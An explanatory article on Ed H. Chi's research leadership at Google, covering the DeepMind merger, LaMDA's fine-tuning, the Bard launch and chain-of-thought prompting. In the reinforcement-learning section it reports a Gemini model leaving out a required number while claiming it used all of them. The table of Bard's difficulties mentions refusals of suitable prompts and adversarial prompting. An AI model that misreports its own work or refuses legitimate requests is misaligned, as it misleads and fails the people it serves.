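# Ed H. Chi's leadership at Google from LaMDA and Bard to Gemini

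## Chi's posts at Google and the merger of its AI laboratories

Ed H. Chi (紀懷新) is a computer scientist from Taiwan and a Vice President of Research at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models. Chi joined Google in 2011 after more than a decade of research on how people use the web, and has since led teams working on recommendation systems, the company's first chatbots and reasoning in language models.

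A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos or apps, to show a user. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and hold conversations. Its training starts with a long general stage, pre-training, which takes most of the money and computing power. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and behaves. According to the Taiwanese article *Google Bard 官方大解密* (roughly, "Google Bard officially decoded"), Chi told reporters at Google's Taiwan office in 2023 that pre-training is like primary school, fine-tuning (a form of post-training) is like middle school, and writing a clever prompt is like cramming just before the exam.

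### From web surfers to Google Brain

Chi earned three degrees at the University of Minnesota, the last a 1999 doctorate on information visualization, and went straight to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). According to Chi's résumé, the main project of the early years there was Information Scent, whose researchers studied how people find their way around the web and applied their findings to analyzing websites. From 2007 Chi ran PARC's Augmented Social Cognition group, which worked on how social websites help groups of people remember, think and reason. The résumé also lists a 2009 system from this period that recommended news and conversations to Twitter users, so Chi was interested in recommendation before joining Google.

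Sources disagree about when that job began. The Taiwanese article gives 2013 as the year Chi joined, but the résumé shows Chi leaving PARC and starting at Google in February 2011. The résumé is more reliable, since it gives months and leaves no gap between the two employers. The later year probably comes from Chi's short biographies, which give a count of product improvements "since 2013". The earliest Google launch on the résumé, a translation feature for the social network Google+, also dates from 2013.

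| From | Post | Work Chi lists under it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | Staff Research Scientist and Tech Lead | Social search, recommendation, friend suggestions on Google+ |
| May 2015 | Senior Staff Research Scientist and Team Lead | Recommender systems for YouTube and the Google Play store |
| October 2017 | Principal Scientist and Team Lead, Google Brain | A 70-person team on machine learning and recommendation |
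| April 2021 | Distinguished Scientist and Senior Lead, Google Brain, later Google DeepMind | A 120-person group, with dialogue systems added |
| Between August 2023 and 2025 | Vice President of Research, Google DeepMind | Language models, reasoning, recommendation, planning |

Nobody seems to have announced the promotion in the last row. Chi has not updated the résumé to include it, so Distinguished Scientist is still listed there as the current post. In August 2023 Lin and Wu, in *Google Gemini challenges ChatGPT*, called Chi "a distinguished researcher", and the Taiwanese article gave the title as Distinguished Scientist. The first biography with the new title is Chi (2025), if the copyright year at the foot of the page reflects its date.

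Chi's *Curriculum Vitae*, posted for a science camp in Taiwan in 2024, still gives the title "Distinguished Scientist at Google DeepMind". This is weak evidence that Chi was still waiting for the promotion to vice president in 2024, because the organizers may well have posted an old biography. The text credits Chi with more than 660 product improvements, while reporters were already writing of more than 700 in August 2023. The dates do support the conclusion that Chi was a Distinguished Scientist during the merger of April 2023 and became a vice president some time after it.

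A third title, "Research Platform Lead", falls between those two. Chi's own biographies use it for the work on Bard, Google's first public chatbot. It seems to be a project role rather than a rank, because the résumé does not list it among the dated posts. The résumé instead includes Bard in a list of products Chi helped launch, next to LaMDA, the dialogue model behind Bard's first version. The Taiwanese reporters described Chi as leading language-model research and the development of Bard, but they were covering a Google-organized event at which Chi was the speaker.

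### Why Google combined Brain and DeepMind

Until April 2023 Google had two large AI laboratories. DeepMind, in London, began in 2010 as an independent company, which Google later bought. It became known for AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that people at Google tended to see DeepMind as a place for ideas that might have no direct use in Google's products.

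Google Brain was the deep-learning group within Google Research, the division that produced the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Brain worked more closely with Google's products than DeepMind did; Chi's work on YouTube is an example. Data Center Dynamics reported that the two laboratories competed for attention and resources. DeepMind's founders had also asked for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, which Google refused in 2021 while pressing them to release more products.

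On April 20, 2023, Google announced that it would combine the two laboratories into one unit, Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in *Google DeepMind* that putting the talent into one team, backed by Google's computing power, would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". In a separate note to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) added that the company needed to simplify how it made decisions.

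Alba and Love gave a less flattering reason for the merger, which was that Google was trying not to fall behind. OpenAI's ChatGPT had become a huge success, and Google employees had told Bloomberg that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms in its hurry to catch up. The reporters also noted that in February Alphabet, Google's parent company, had said it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the ventures with less immediate effect on the business, and would treat it as a corporate cost. So Alphabet was already pulling DeepMind closer two months before the merger.

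Gemini's leaders have since given a more practical explanation. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* contains the text of a 2026 conversation in which Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, recalls several groups building large general-purpose models at once. Dean was helping to steer Brain's efforts, including the language models PaLM and PaLM 2, while Oriol Vinyals was leading similar work at DeepMind. Each side had only part of the company's computing power and only some of its best ideas, and the teams weren't really collaborating. Dean wrote a half-page memo arguing that this was silly and that they should build one model together. The name Gemini, Latin for "twins", refers to the two laboratories.

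The argument in that conversation for building one model, rather than keeping two laboratories under one chief, was about scale. A single large language model can do many different jobs, so its builders gain more from concentrating people and machines on it than from spreading them over several smaller models. Noam Shazeer, another of the leaders, preferred one unified team to "five small, fragmented ones". Vinyals recalled that Google's products already used many machine-learning models, and that one model stronger than the average of these would be a big step forward for all the products together. Koray Kavukcuoglu, from DeepMind, said that AI research had once been more academic, with exploration mattering more than team organization, and that by 2023 each large model had become a major operation.

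These recollections come from people who came out of the merger in charge, talking to a Google DeepMind colleague, and none of those present had a reason to defend the old arrangement. Still, the account fits what Google wrote at the time. Pichai's announcement gave Dean a first project, "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", meaning models that handle images or sound as well as text. Vinyals believes work on Gemini started in early 2023, and Hassabis wrote in April of having coordinated with Dean and others "over recent months", so the shared model was probably as much a cause of the merger as a result. Competition with OpenAI and the waste Dean describes are also compatible reasons for the merger, because duplicated effort is easier to tolerate when no rival is ahead.

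The merger also changed the researchers' job. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind told a 2025 conference that the new laboratory's task went beyond basic research to building models and delivering them to the rest of Google and to outside users, according to a summary by the conference's organizer, AI Engineer. This was perhaps less of a change for Chi, who had spent the previous decade getting research into YouTube and Google Play, than for DeepMind's scientists in London.

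### Where Chi stood in the new laboratory

Hassabis became chief executive of the combined laboratory and held the post until the reshuffle described in Time's *Inside Google DeepMind's Reshuffle After CEO Demis Hassabis Steps Aside* (2026). Dean became Google's Chief Scientist, reporting to Pichai and advising both Google DeepMind and what remained of Google Research. Pichai called this an "elevated role". Two unnamed people told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams.

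Kavukcuoglu was the central figure on the research side below Hassabis, and also took charge of a new Scientific Board to oversee the laboratory's progress and direction. Tech Newsday's *Google forms new AI research unit, Google DeepMind* (2023) identified Zoubin Ghahramani as the lead of Google Brain. Ghahramani joined the research leadership and reported to Kavukcuoglu. Eli Collins became Vice President of Product. Hassabis named these people in the note to staff, but not Chi.

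That puts Chi at least one level below the laboratory's chiefs. Chi's group had belonged to Brain, so Chi's most likely reporting line in 2023 ran through Ghahramani and Kavukcuoglu to Hassabis. But no source confirms who Chi's manager was, and reporting lines often change in a reorganization. Chi counted 120 people in the group, and Google Research's *Ed H. Chi* page describes them as "several machine learning research teams", so there must have been team leads between Chi and most of the researchers.

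Lin and Wu went further, writing that Chi "leads the machine learning division at Google DeepMind". This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's note, in which no such division appears, or with Chi's own figure of 120 people, since nearly everyone at Google DeepMind works on machine learning in some sense. The reporters probably mistook a description of one large group for a description of the whole laboratory.

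Chi's later title, Vice President of Research, does not show how much of the laboratory's research he directs either, since evidently its holder may direct most of that research or only part of it. Kavukcuoglu held the same title when he took over the Scientific Board, and he later became the laboratory's chief technology officer.

### What a research manager does

At this level, a manager's job is mostly to give other people the means to do research. The manager hires, decides which projects to start and which to drop, argues for a share of the company's computers, and finds product teams willing to use the results. The Gemini leaders' conversation includes examples of this work, though they concern Dean, who ranked well above Chi. For about three years in Google's early days, Dean screened every engineering résumé that came in. He telephoned Shazeer in 2000 and Vinyals around 2012 to persuade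 them to accept their offers. When Vinyals ran out of processors during a project that trained 50 image models on 300 million pictures, Dean doubled the team's capacity by changing a number on an internal site. The resulting paper doesn't mention this change, but the project might have stalled without it.

Chi's résumé has traces of the same kind of work. It lists around fifty interns and students since 2000 and a grant budget of more than $2 million for outside academics. Several of the interns later became his co-authors. Jilin Chen came to PARC as an intern in 2009 and was still writing papers with Chi in 2020. Alex Beutel, an intern in 2015, and Francois Belletti, an intern in 2017, co-wrote a 2019 paper about recommendation with him. This is decent evidence that Chi found good people early and kept working with them, but it doesn't show who chose the projects.

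Author lists are weak evidence of Chi's role in a project. Chi is fifty-ninth of sixty authors on the LaMDA paper. The dblp computer science bibliography lists Chi twenty-ninth of thirty-five on a 2024 paper about fine-tuning language models, one place before Dean. Late places in machine-learning papers often go to senior people, so these positions are consistent with Chi having overseen the work. They are equally consistent with Chi having supplied staff and computers, commented on a draft, or managed someone who did the main part. A manager can also make a project possible without being listed as an author.

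Biographies do describe management, but the subject usually writes them and they go out of date. Google Research's page still lists Chi as a Distinguished Scientist in Google Brain, a group that has not existed under that name since 2023. Who gets the credit can also change from one version to the next. On that older page, "his team" has delivered more than 420 product improvements. In the *Curriculum Vitae*, Chi himself has delivered more than 660. The 2025 biography lists more than 1,000, alongside a revenue figure that Chi gives as "$xxB+", with the digits left out.

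## From LaMDA to the launch of Bard

By his own account, Chi oversaw modeling and post-training for LaMDA, Google's language model for dialogue, and then helped launch Bard. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google built the model, and shows what modeling and post-training involved more clearly than who did the work.

### How LaMDA worked

The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Google pre-trained it on 1.56 trillion words. Half of the data came from conversations on public forums, and the rest from Wikipedia, other web pages and programming sites. The training took almost 58 days on 1,024 of Google's own AI chips. Google had trained Meena, an earlier chatbot about one-fiftieth the size, on only 40 billion words.

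To improve LaMDA's answers after pre-training, the team had paid online crowdworkers talk to it and rate its replies. To assess quality, the raters judged whether a reply made sense, was specific to the conversation, and was interesting. Making sense was too easy a test on its own, because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on it.

To assess safety, raters checked replies against a list of rules prohibiting content such as dangerous advice, slurs and medical claims. Some of the conversations came from people who were asked to provoke bad replies. To assess factual accuracy, the team looked at replies that made claims about the outside world and measured the share supported by authoritative sources, which it called groundedness.

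LaMDA then learned to predict these ratings, so one network could both write replies and grade them. At each turn it wrote several candidates and dropped any with a predicted safety score below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the predicted probability of a favorable rating, and sent the user the winner. The team also used the graders to clean up training data. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training set, kept the best 800,000 and trained the model further on those.

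In a last round of fine-tuning, LaMDA was trained to look things up. Crowdworkers researched the claims in its drafts and rewrote the unsupported ones, and the model learned to imitate them. It drafted a reply, sent a query to a set of tools (a search system, a calculator and a translator), read the results, then either searched again or wrote a corrected answer. In one example, LaMDA wrote in a draft that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, whose career ended before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions. Two searches found no support for this, and the final reply instead mentioned Gascoigne's background in Japanese flower arrangement, with a link.

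### What the fine-tuning achieved

The scores below are percentages of replies, as judged by crowdworkers.

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, pre-trained only | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 |
| 137 billion, pre-trained only | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
| 2 billion, all fine-tuning | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 |
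| 137 billion, fine-tuning for quality and safety | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 |
| 137 billion, all fine-tuning | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

Increasing model size did little for safety, and the smallest model with fine-tuning was safer than the largest without it. Groundedness depended on both size and fine-tuning, and the largest model gained another five points from learning to use the tools. The fine-tuning used less than 0.001% as much human-rated data as the data used in pre-training.

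The finished model was not yet a reliable product. In one sample conversation, LaMDA correctly denied that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, but a few turns later said he had brought back moon rocks. More than a quarter of its factual replies had no support in known sources, and about one in twenty of its replies to the provocative test prompts broke the safety rules. Crowdworkers who could use search did better on both measures. LaMDA scored higher than they did on interestingness, but Thoppilan and colleagues thought this a weak comparison because the crowdworkers were not paid to be interesting. Another limitation was that the safety raters were all in the United States.

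### Chi's part in LaMDA

Thoppilan and colleagues published no notes on who did what, so the only evidence in the paper for checking Chi's claim is his late place in the author list. Chi's résumé adds dialogue systems to his group's work from April 2021, nine months before the paper appeared, and Google Research lists "dialog modeling" among the subjects of his teams. Some of the people working on LaMDA therefore probably reported to him. His biography is the only source for the claim that he oversaw LaMDA's post-training as a whole.

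If he did, it was an important job, because fine-tuning produced most of the gains in the table. But other people were more visible. Two Google Brain engineers, Cheng and Thoppilan, signed the company's public announcement, *LaMDA* (2022). Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, the paper's second and fourth authors, had left Google by the time it came out.

One of the paper's experiments tested LaMDA as a music recommender, a role close to Chi's own specialty. The team set up the role with a few opening messages, and crowdworkers found 57% of LaMDA's replies helpful, compared with 31% for the model without fine-tuning. About 7% of the replies contained a broken link. Chi's group may have contributed to this test, but the only evidence I know of is the overlap in subject.

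### The hurried launch of Bard

Google did not turn LaMDA into a public chatbot straight away. Fortune (2023) described the company as more cautious than OpenAI about who could try its models. The novelist Robin Sloan, one of the few outsiders with access to a Google writing assistant, found it impressive at first and then disappointing "in a thousand little ways". Thoppilan and colleagues had also warned that people might mistake such a system for a human or credit it with a personality, and that others might use it to deceive or impersonate. The worry about personality proved realistic in 2022, when a Google engineer called LaMDA "sentient". Because Google was known for its search engine, it also had more to lose from false answers than a startup did.

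OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and its success reportedly set off a "code red" at Google (Fortune, 2023). Pichai announced Bard on February 6, 2023. In the announcement, quoted in *Google announces 'Bard' powered by LaMDA*, Google said it chose a much smaller version of LaMDA because a model that needs less computing power can serve more people and so bring in more feedback.

The announcement went badly. In a promotional clip, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took in 2004. Google's value fell by $100 billion overnight, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT*. At the launch event, the presenters couldn't find the phone they needed for a demonstration.

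Some of the harshest critics worked at Google. The Taiwanese article *Google 員工直指 Bard AI 發表會既拙劣、短視又急就章,非常的「不 Google」* (roughly, "Google staff call the Bard launch botched, short-sighted and rushed, very 'un-Google'") retold a CNBC report that employees had mocked the event on the company's internal forum and given its leaders failing grades. Samar Fatima, a researcher at RMIT University in Australia, called the announcement a "knee jerk response" that could harm the AI industry.

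Google was more careful this time when it opened Bard to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on March 21. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) called it "an early experiment" and included one of Bard's mistakes, a wrong scientific name for a houseplant. Bard often offered several drafts of an answer, and a "Google it" button helped users check its answers. Google also limited the length of conversations. In a launch message quoted by Entrepreneur, the company warned that "Things will go wrong" and called user feedback critical.

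Later, a Google representative told Search Engine Journal that the company had been open from the start about Bard inventing facts, and pointed to an overview of Bard's limitations by James Manyika, Google's head of technology and society. This is a fair defense of the March release, where users knew they were trying something unfinished. It is a weaker defense of the February clip, because Google chose the example and could have checked it with a search.

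Sissie Hsiao, a vice president of product, and Eli Collins, a vice president of research, signed the March post. Jack Krawczyk, a senior product director, also spoke for Bard in the press, as Smithsonian Magazine noted. Chi was not among these public representatives. According to an undated biography on Academia Sinica's website, Chi "helped" launch Bard as Research Platform Lead. "Helped" seems about right, because Hsiao and Collins had at least as good a claim to have led the launch, and the research role Chi describes would have been one part of a larger effort.

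### Chi's briefing in Taipei

Google moved Bard to PaLM 2, a stronger language model, in May 2023. Bard began to support Traditional Chinese on July 13, according to *Google Bard 今起正式支援繁體中文* ("Google Bard now officially supports Traditional Chinese"). Chi held a press briefing in Taipei on August 16, according to GPT Newsroom's *Google’s Bard.ChatGPT competes with the popular conversational AI trend!* (2023), a repost of a Taiwanese television report.

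The fullest account is in *Google Bard 官方大解密*. Asked why Google had seemed slow, Chi said the company had worked on AI since 2011 and had long used it in products such as Maps and the Lens camera tool. He cited Google papers behind the current chatbots, including *A Neural Conversational Model*, which he presented as a foundation of LaMDA, and the paper that introduced the transformer. This is good evidence that Google wasn't late to the research, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT reached the public first.

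Chi presented Bard as an unfinished product. Google wanted to learn how much people valued different uses, such as translation, summaries or help with a child's mathematics. The team thought the hardest problem with large language models was finding out which uses mattered most, and gave this as the main reason for releasing Bard. Google's choice of a small model in February fits this explanation, although competition with OpenAI surely explains the timing better.

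In the comparison of training with schooling, Chi was unwilling to call Bard an advanced student because Google couldn't promise that it would avoid elementary mistakes, even though it could answer some very hard questions.

Chi's main remedy for invented facts was search, and the developers were teaching Bard to use Google Search properly and cite sources, much as LaMDA had learned to check its drafts. He also hoped that models able to write code and reason would make fewer things up. Google had not solved the problem. Four months earlier, as Daniel (2023) reported in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘hallucination problems’ still plague A.I. tech*, Pichai had admitted that he didn't know why it happened. Later in 2023, Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* covered another attempt to fix the problem in Bard with search.

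Reporters also asked why Bard warned users that human reviewers might see their conversations. Chi said reviewers helped establish what the model could do, and that Google filtered their ratings of replies and used them to train Bard. He said Google kept no personal characteristics and used the conversations only as experimental data. This is a company assurance, and removing all personal details would be difficult because people often type them into a chat.

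The most ambitious idea, which came up during the questions, was that a language model might act as a scientist, continue a line of research and even help develop Bard. The article attributes this speculation to Google's technical staff in general, so it may not have been Chi's own idea.

### Five difficulties, and whose list it was

Chi named five problems that made generative AI hard to develop.

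| Difficulty | Meaning | Chi's response |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Replies may be wrong, especially on complex or factual subjects | Use search and cite sources |
| Bias | Replies may reflect prejudices or particular views in the training data | None reported |
| Persona | Replies may suggest that the model has opinions or feelings | Study how to take such replies out of the training data |
| False positives and negatives | The model may refuse suitable prompts and answer unsuitable ones | Adjust how strict the limits are |
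| Adversarial prompting | Users will keep looking for ways to break the model | Draw on experience with Search and keep testing |

The list was probably Google's more than Chi's. The Taiwanese article gives an English label and a one-sentence definition for each item, which looks like text from a prepared slide. Hsiao and Collins had already warned of bias and confident errors in March, and Manyika's overview covered Bard's limitations in more detail. Google executives elsewhere used the same language. Debbie Weinstein, who ran Google's British business, told the BBC that Bard was an "experiment" and that people should check its answers with Search, according to TechRadar's *Google Bard content should be fact-checked, recommends current Google VP*.

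Four of the five problems also appear in the LaMDA paper, all except the refusal of harmless prompts. LaMDA's safety score counted only unsafe replies, so a model could refuse a reasonable question without lowering its score. The hope that better reasoning would reduce invented facts may have been closer to Chi's own view, since his teams were working on reasoning at the time.

Chi also told the reporters that Gemini, then in training, was a cornerstone project for Google DeepMind and would support Bard (Lin and Wu). Google put the first Gemini models into Bard that December (Fortune, 2023) and renamed the chatbot Gemini two months later (Liedtke, 2024). By May 2026, Google counted 900 million regular users of the chatbot (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *How Google is starting to win the AI race*, 2026).

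## Chain-of-thought research and the people behind it

In Taipei, Chi hoped that models able to reason would invent fewer facts. His colleagues in Google Brain had published their best-known work on reasoning the year before. They found that a language model solves harder problems if its prompt includes a few worked examples with intermediate steps, because the model then writes out its own steps. They called this chain-of-thought prompting. Chi's biography lists him as one of the technique's inventors, but other researchers have stronger claims.

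### One problem, with and without the steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrated the method with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. In the ordinary version, the prompt began with a solved problem about tennis balls that gave only the answer, 11. The model then gave the wrong answer for the cafeteria, 27 apples.

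In the second version, the tennis-ball answer included the working: Roger starts with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11. With only that change to the prompt, the same model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered the apple question correctly.

Writing out steps helps partly because a transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If it has to answer immediately, the whole problem must fit into that calculation. Writing out steps gives it more rounds of calculation, and it can read back its earlier results. In the lecture slides *LLM Reasoning*, Zhou (2025) cites a proof that a transformer of constant size can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve, provided the transformer can write a number of tokens proportional to T. A transformer that must answer directly either needs enormous depth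 or can't solve some of these problems at all.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models: Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2, and OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex. They wrote eight worked examples by hand and put the same eight in front of almost every arithmetic problem, without training the models further. Their hardest arithmetic test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps. The table gives the percentage each model solved.

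| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |

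The previous best score was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on thousands of such problems and paired with a second model to check its answers. The largest PaLM model narrowly beat that score with eight examples and no fine-tuning.

The smallest models got worse, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only at around 100 billion parameters. Their results suggest a lower threshold, at least for PaLM, since the 62-billion-parameter version tripled its score. The gain also depended on the problem. On the easiest set, where one step is enough, the largest PaLM model solved 94.1% with or without the method.

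They also used the largest LaMDA model to test whether the steps themselves caused the improvement. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, it solved 6.4% of the problems, about the same as with no steps, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Writing the steps after the answer (6.1%) or writing only an equation (5.4%) didn't help either. The gain seems to depend on the model writing out its reasoning in words before it answers.

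The wording of the examples affected the results, though less than one might fear. When two other co-authors wrote their own versions of the steps, LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6%. On a toy task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the score ranged from 99.6% with one person's examples to 71.4% with another's. Two co-authors failed to write examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items, while a third succeeded completely.

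Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions and found sound reasoning in all but two, which had reached the right number by luck. Nearly half of 50 wrong solutions needed only a small fix, such as correcting an arithmetic error. The team did not settle whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", and warned that its steps are not guaranteed to be correct.

### Self-consistency

Two months later, much of the same group found a simple way to improve on this. A model usually writes the likeliest next token each time, which gives one chain of steps and one answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, added some randomness, had the model solve each problem 40 times and took the most common answer. In symbols, if aᵢ is the final answer of chain i, the method picks the answer a that maximizes

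Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between them. PaLM's most likely chain left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two of the sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The method relies on correct chains reaching the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers because there are many ways to be wrong.

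Voting raised the largest PaLM model's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%, and LaMDA's from 17.1% to 27.7%. The stronger of two OpenAI models went from 60.1% to 78.0%. UL2, the smallest model, gained about three points. Voting also helped on some language tasks where writing out steps had made PaLM perform worse.

Voting among chains of thought needs no human ratings or extra training, unlike LaMDA's method of grading its own candidate replies. Its main drawback is the computing power it uses, although Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 chains usually give most of the benefit. It also works only where answers are easy to compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it couldn't have replaced LaMDA's grader in open conversation.

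The experiments also showed that an answer was more likely to be right when more of the chains agreed on it, so the size of the majority gives a rough measure of confidence. The model's own probabilities were much less informative. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that chain, adjusted for length, produced almost the same score (74.1%) as an unweighted vote, because the model assigned about the same probability to good and bad chains.

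### From prompting to reinforcement learning

Users no longer need either method to make a leading model reason, because developers now train models to do it. In his slides, Zhou calls prompting "weird", since nobody would show a person similar problems with solutions before asking them a question. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question needs no examples but worked less well. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the largest PaLM model solved 43.0% of GSM8K problems that way.

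An obvious next step was to fine-tune models on solutions written by people. According to Zhou, this generalizes poorly to new kinds of problems, and adding more such data helps little. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own solutions instead. The model attempts many problems, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Then the cycle repeats. Zhou considers a reliable checker more important than the choice of learning algorithm. The need for a checker is also the main limit of the approach, because many tasks can't be checked automatically.

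One of Zhou's examples shows why checking matters. A Gemini model from December 2024 had to make 2025 from the numbers 1 to 10, using each once, with only addition and multiplication. It used the fact that 2025 is 45 × 45 to produce (10 × 4 + 5) × (9 × 3 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1). This solution leaves out the 6, although the model's output included a claim that it had used every number. Zhou presents the example as human-like reasoning, and the use of the square is clever.

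OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early prominent model of this kind. Wei, who had moved to OpenAI by then and worked on o1, describes it as trained "to do chain-of-thought reasoning via reinforcement learning".

### How new was the idea?

Chi says he "initiated and oversaw" work on language-model reasoning at Google Brain, "including co-inventing Chain-of-Thought". Whether "co-inventing" is fair depends on how one defines the invention.

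The use of written-out steps predated the work of Wei and colleagues, who credited a 2017 paper by Wang Ling and others with pioneering the use of steps in ordinary language to solve math problems. They also noted that OpenAI researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3 on such solutions in 2021. Both earlier groups trained their models on the steps.

The closest predecessor to the chain-of-thought paper came from Google only a month or so earlier. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) had models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model wrote 9 + 7 = 6 carry 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, and then the answer, 86. Models that learned this way could add numbers longer than any in their training data, while models without a scratchpad failed completely. The team also had models trace short computer programs line by line.

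Most of this work involved training, but in one experiment Nye and colleagues gave a 137-billion-parameter model four worked examples in its prompt and asked it to evaluate polynomials. It got 20.1% right with intermediate steps and 8.8% without them. This method was very close to chain-of-thought prompting, though it had a different name and was applied to a narrower task.

Later surveys distinguish scratchpads from chain-of-thought prompting. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits chain-of-thought prompting to Wei's group and describes scratchpads as earlier work focused on programs. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a scratchpad as working memory that later steps reuse, and a chain of thought as a plain sequence. This second distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because the model can use everything it has already written in both cases.

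Wei and colleagues made the method simpler and more widely applicable. Their steps were ordinary sentences, so the same approach worked for arithmetic, common-sense questions and plans for a robot, and anyone with access to a large model could use it without training anything. They also showed how strongly the effect depended on model size. The two groups knew of each other's work. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both papers, and Wei's group thanked four of his co-authors on the scratchpad paper for discussions.

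Chi can fairly call himself a co-inventor of chain-of-thought prompting as a general method, as can the other eight authors. The claim would be too strong if it included the underlying idea of having a model show its work. Wei, the first author, claims less than Chi does, writing only that his work "popularized" the method.

### Chi's claim and Zhou's

"Initiated and oversaw" is harder to assess because Zhou makes a similar claim. Zhou's home page from about 2023 uses the title "Founder and lead of the Reasoning Team" at Google DeepMind. Zhou also lists chain of thought and self-consistency among the key ideas from that team's work in the abstract of an undated Wharton School talk, also called *LLM Reasoning*.

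Both accounts can be true if Zhou founded and ran the team within a larger group that Chi managed. Chi's rank at the time makes this plausible. But neither Chi nor Zhou mentions the other's role, and a manager who backs a project initiates it in a weaker sense than the researcher who proposes it.

The papers suggest that Zhou was the scientific leader. Both list Zhou last, the senior position, and give Zhou and the first author as contacts. Chi is seventh of nine authors on the first paper and fifth of eight on the second. Zhou and Wei also wrote Google's blog post introducing the method to the public.

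Their earlier work suggests the same. Zhou had been publishing since 2016 on getting neural networks to reason and write programs, while Chi's background was in recommendation and the social web. Chi first appears as a co-author in Zhou's list of publications in 2022, and then seven times in about a year.

The best evidence for Chi among those seven is a 2022 paper on least-to-most prompting, a technique in which the model breaks a hard problem into easier ones and solves them in order. Zhou is the first of its ten authors and Chi the last, which would make sense if Zhou did much of the work and Chi was the senior person overseeing it. Chi also kept publishing with Zhou's team after the merger, including two papers on reasoning in 2024. His involvement was real and lasted for years, but I would read "initiated" as meaning that he backed the research, not that he had the idea.

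### Who worked for Chi?

Wei was very junior when this research began. According to his CV, he joined Google Brain in October 2020 as an AI Resident and became a Research Engineer in December 2021, a month before the chain-of-thought paper appeared. Google promoted him twice more within a year, and he left for OpenAI in February 2023. The CV doesn't list a manager.

Wei joined Meta's superintelligence laboratory in July 2025 and left in November 2026 to become chief scientist of Mercor, according to 机器之心's *思维链之父Jason Wei离开Meta，加盟200亿美元AI独角兽* (2026; roughly, "Jason Wei, father of chain of thought, leaves Meta for a $20 billion AI unicorn"). Mercor recruits experts in fields such as law and finance to produce training data and tests for AI developers. The move suits Wei's work at OpenAI after his chain-of-thought research, which included several tests of what models know and can find out.

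Quoc Le, who co-wrote both 2022 papers, has also left Google. According to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026; roughly, "Star AI researcher once offered $1.5 billion by Zuckerberg announces departure from Meta"), Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers resigned in August 2026 to found an AI startup, Discovery Loop, and Le joined it.

| Researcher | Latest post with a clear date | Evidence of working under Chi |
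|---|---|---|
| Jason Wei | Mercor, November 2026 | Shared papers only |
| Denny Zhou | Google DeepMind, April 2025 | Shared papers; probably the same part of Brain |
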